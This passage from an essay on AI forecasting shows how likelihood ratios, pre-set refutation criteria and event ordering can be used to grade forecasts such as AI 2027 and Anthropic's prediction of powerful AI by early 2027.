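A miss counts heavily against a forecaster only if they had nearly ruled out what happened and the rival had expected it. If both had given 2027 a 40% chance, the ratio would be 1 and the miss would be no reason to believe one over the other. The table also shows that a hit can count for much more than a miss. A forecaster who gives an event 10% when everyone else gives it 1% gains a factor of 10 if it happens, and it would take about 24 independent misses of the same kind to cancel that gain.

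Real rivals' probabilities are often too close for one result to end the argument. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AIs better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. If the explosion hasn't happened by then, the evidence will favour Erdil by a factor of at least 1.6 (0.80/0.50). If it has, the evidence will favour Kokotajlo by a factor of at least 2.5 (0.50/0.20). The two men agree that their probabilities are not hugely different.

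A critic who lists the late predictions in *AI 2027* should also count the misses of rival forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and they were off only slightly.

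### Which predictions separate the rival views?

An outcome's likelihood ratio differs from 1 only if the rival scenarios assign it different probabilities, and their predictions for the next year or two may be mostly the same. The blogger Steve Newman contrasted an "explosive" view of AI with an "it's complicated" view, in which real-world obstacles slow its effects. He wrote that the two views "do not diverge in their predictions" until what he called strong AGI arrives.

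Lifland objected that, taken literally, this meant nobody could get any evidence to distinguish the views before then, although much of Newman's own post tried to distinguish them. Lifland expected plenty of evidence beforehand, but thought people would have to interpret it carefully and run experiments to gather more. He worried that they wouldn't change their minds without obvious, decisive evidence. Newman agreed that he had overstated the point and revised it to say that the views do not diverge "much", but wondered whether even that was enough.

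Lifland was right to object. If the views made the same predictions until strong AGI, no hit or miss before then could help us choose between them.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Economists have disputed the middle step, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and extra labour achieves little if experiments are the bottleneck. Davidson thinks extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting this limit, which rules out the strongest version of the economists' view. The limit could still take effect later, which he had always found more plausible.

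Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI research would be automated soon, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. A grader should treat a hit or a miss the same way, assessing each link in the causal account separately.

Tadepalli makes a similar point about a later link. People who expect AGI to take a long time usually accept that AI may become superhuman at AI research, but they doubt that it will then quickly become superhuman at everything else, because that may require data from other fields that is slow to collect. METR studied only research at an AI company, so Tadepalli sees nothing in its report that should change their minds. The most informative miss for them would be if AGI still hadn't arrived several years after AI research was fully automated.

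Some of Lunt's predictions do separate the views. He argued that the design of large language models makes them bad at the unconscious, exploratory thinking behind new ideas. He predicted that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027, and that people would by then broadly acknowledge that these models were reaching a plateau. METR's estimate already counts heavily against the first prediction. His forecast that the market for AI companions would at least double is compatible with either view.

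Erdil's predictions for 2027 are also less useful than they seem for deciding between him and Kokotajlo. Erdil expects AIs that can beat any video game on Steam, an online games shop, and that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in the same year, so he presumably expects both of these as well. If they come true, neither forecaster will gain on the other, and a miss would count more against Kokotajlo.

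### Fixing the refutation in advance

Critics can avoid some of these arguments by deciding, before a forecast's date arrives, what would refute it. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did this in late 2025 for a forecast by Anthropic. In March of that year, Anthropic had told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines".

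Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* replaces this with three abilities that powerful AI should have: automating AI research almost completely, automating the remote work of scientific research at a typical company or laboratory in most relevant fields, and doing the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The prediction is clearly false if AIs obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Redwood Research thought "early 2027" naturally meant the first third of the year but allowed the first half. It gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true and expected it to be clearly false by mid-2027.

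This test is generous to Anthropic. If AIs can automate AI research by July 2027 but can't replace most office workers, the prediction will hardly be true, but it won't be clearly false. The test still makes sense, because Redwood Research wanted a result that both sides would have to accept, and a company's own staff can easily tell whether AI is doing their research.

Anthropic's confidence was harder to determine. It wrote "we expect" on its blog, but its submission to the government said that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Redwood Research assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. On that assumption, a miss would nearly halve the odds of Anthropic's view against Redwood Research's (a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.94, or 0.53). If "could" meant only 25%, a miss would reduce them by about a fifth (0.75/0.94, or 0.80).

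Redwood Research also wanted evidence before July 2027. Anthropic had made few intermediate predictions, so Redwood Research constructed some by taking the timeline of *AI 2027* and compressing it to 60% of its length:

| Date | Research engineers work faster by a factor of | Length of engineering task that AIs usually complete |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Two weeks |
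| September 2026 | About 5 | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does nearly all research engineering | – |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI arrives | – |

Its own expectation for December 2026 was a factor of 1.75 and tasks of nearly a day. It wrote that this outcome would "pretty dramatically falsify" Anthropic's perspective, and that the company should then admit its mistake. It also said that a match with the table in June 2026 would raise its probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%.

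Redwood Research soon revised its own views in response to events. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), it nearly doubled its probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. It also admitted that it had underestimated AIs on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It had expected AIs to handle tasks of this kind that were four times as long as those they could handle on METR's tests, but the actual factor was about 20.

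The intermediate steps turned out to be hard to grade, as Redwood Research had warned they might be. According to Tadepalli, METR described informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made their work up to 12 times faster by October 2026, which is well ahead of the table. He prefers a survey in which OpenAI's researchers estimated how much computing power or how many colleagues they would give up to keep the newest AI. He calculates that their answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times, far behind the table. But OpenAI asked them to compare the newest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the survey leaves out whatever speed-up GPT-5.2 provided. Neither figure is enough to determine whether Anthropic's forecast was on track.

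Anthropic has since given a looser date. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws continued for "a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. If powerful AI arrives in early 2028, the June forecast will be right and the March 2025 forecast wrong, and a grader should record both results.

Anthropic has also set a test for the causal account. Its safety policy, in force since July 2026, defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly attributable to AI and not to more computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, while the company had said that week that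 it "may imminently" do so. They disagree about a few months. A test that could refute the account would reverse this one, by naming a level of automation at which progress must have doubled.

### The missing Chinese project

In August, the AI Futures Project marked the prediction of a centralised Chinese AI project as a miss, and no such project had appeared by the start of December. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were competing independently. This could count against the scenario's causal account or only against one chapter.

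To judge whether a miss refutes a scenario, a grader can remove the missed event from the plot and check what else changes. If China's centralisation of AI is removed, the feedback loop remains, since OpenBrain's AIs would speed up OpenBrain's research whatever China did. The politics of the story depend more on China, because OpenBrain's leaders fear losing their lead to it. But a close rival would be enough to cause that fear, even if it weren't nationalised. The August grading put Chinese models about four months behind by one index, not far from the six months in the story, so much of the pressure exists without the centralisation.

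Another miss in the same chapter may even make a later prediction more likely. In the story, OpenBrain's security by mid-2026 is good enough to keep out criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that level, although it thought they might look better if judged only on how well they protect model weights. If their security is worse than in the story, China will find it easier to steal a model in 2027.

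The missing project counts more against the authors' skill at predicting politics. Nardo sees the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical forecasts were mostly right but whose political and cultural ones mostly weren't. Kokotajlo did foresee American restrictions on chip exports, though he dated them too late. Still, similar weaknesses in two scenarios are better evidence than one missed event, so readers should probably trust the political forecasts in the group's next scenario less than the technical ones.

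Nardo's impression is that the AI Futures Project's models treat the political response to AI as an outside factor. If so, wrong political predictions can refute the story, in which governments and a committee vote decide the outcome, but not the models. The group shouldn't dismiss such misses as incidental.

### Slow, or going somewhere else?

The AI Futures Project stretches a scenario's dates only if events are "roughly on track" but slow, and not if they are "veering off in a different direction entirely". In February 2026 the group guessed that even by the end of the year it would be hard to be highly confident whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. That guess has held up, since in November the group gave AGI before 2028 roughly even odds, while Tadepalli, who had read the same METR report, thought it unlikely.

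The order of events can help distinguish a scenario that is merely slow from one that events are departing from. In a slow scenario, events happen in roughly the predicted order, with similar proportional delays. When events are departing from the scenario, some happen early while others that should have come first never happen. By late 2026, the acceleration of research was ahead of the scenario's schedule, but the Chinese project had not begun. A single verdict on the whole scenario would hide that the technical plot was on course while the political plot may have been diverging.

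Without such a rule, critics can object that stretching lets the authors explain away any delay. The story has AI first automating coding in its 21st month. If this happens in December 2030, 68 months after publication, the authors could report that events had run at 31% of the story's speed. They could calculate a multiplier like this for any date, so no date can refute the story.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors can reply that they move their forecasts both ways. In 2025 they moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier, in an April update subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" This answers the suspicion that they only ever postpone, but not the objection about their causal account, which they kept throughout.

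A better reply is that stretching the timeline counts against a forecast if graders keep the original probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030, and a rival gives each year 1%. If nothing happens in 2027, the forecaster's likelihood ratio against the rival is 0.81. It falls to 0.61 after an empty 2028, 0.41 after 2029 and 0.21 after 2030. No single year refutes the forecaster, but four empty years cut the odds of their view against the rival's to about a fifth of what they were, and stretching the timeline by a new multiplier each year doesn't restore them.

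The AI Futures Project could answer the rest of the objection by setting a limit now, much as the scorecard for *Situational Awareness* lists what would change its verdicts. For instance, it might say it will stop pushing back the scenario's dates if coding automation hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, which corresponds to a pace of 37.5%. The causal account needs a separate limit, because a late start doesn't test it. The group could abandon that account if AIs had done nearly all of a leading company's research for a year and the company was progressing no faster than before.
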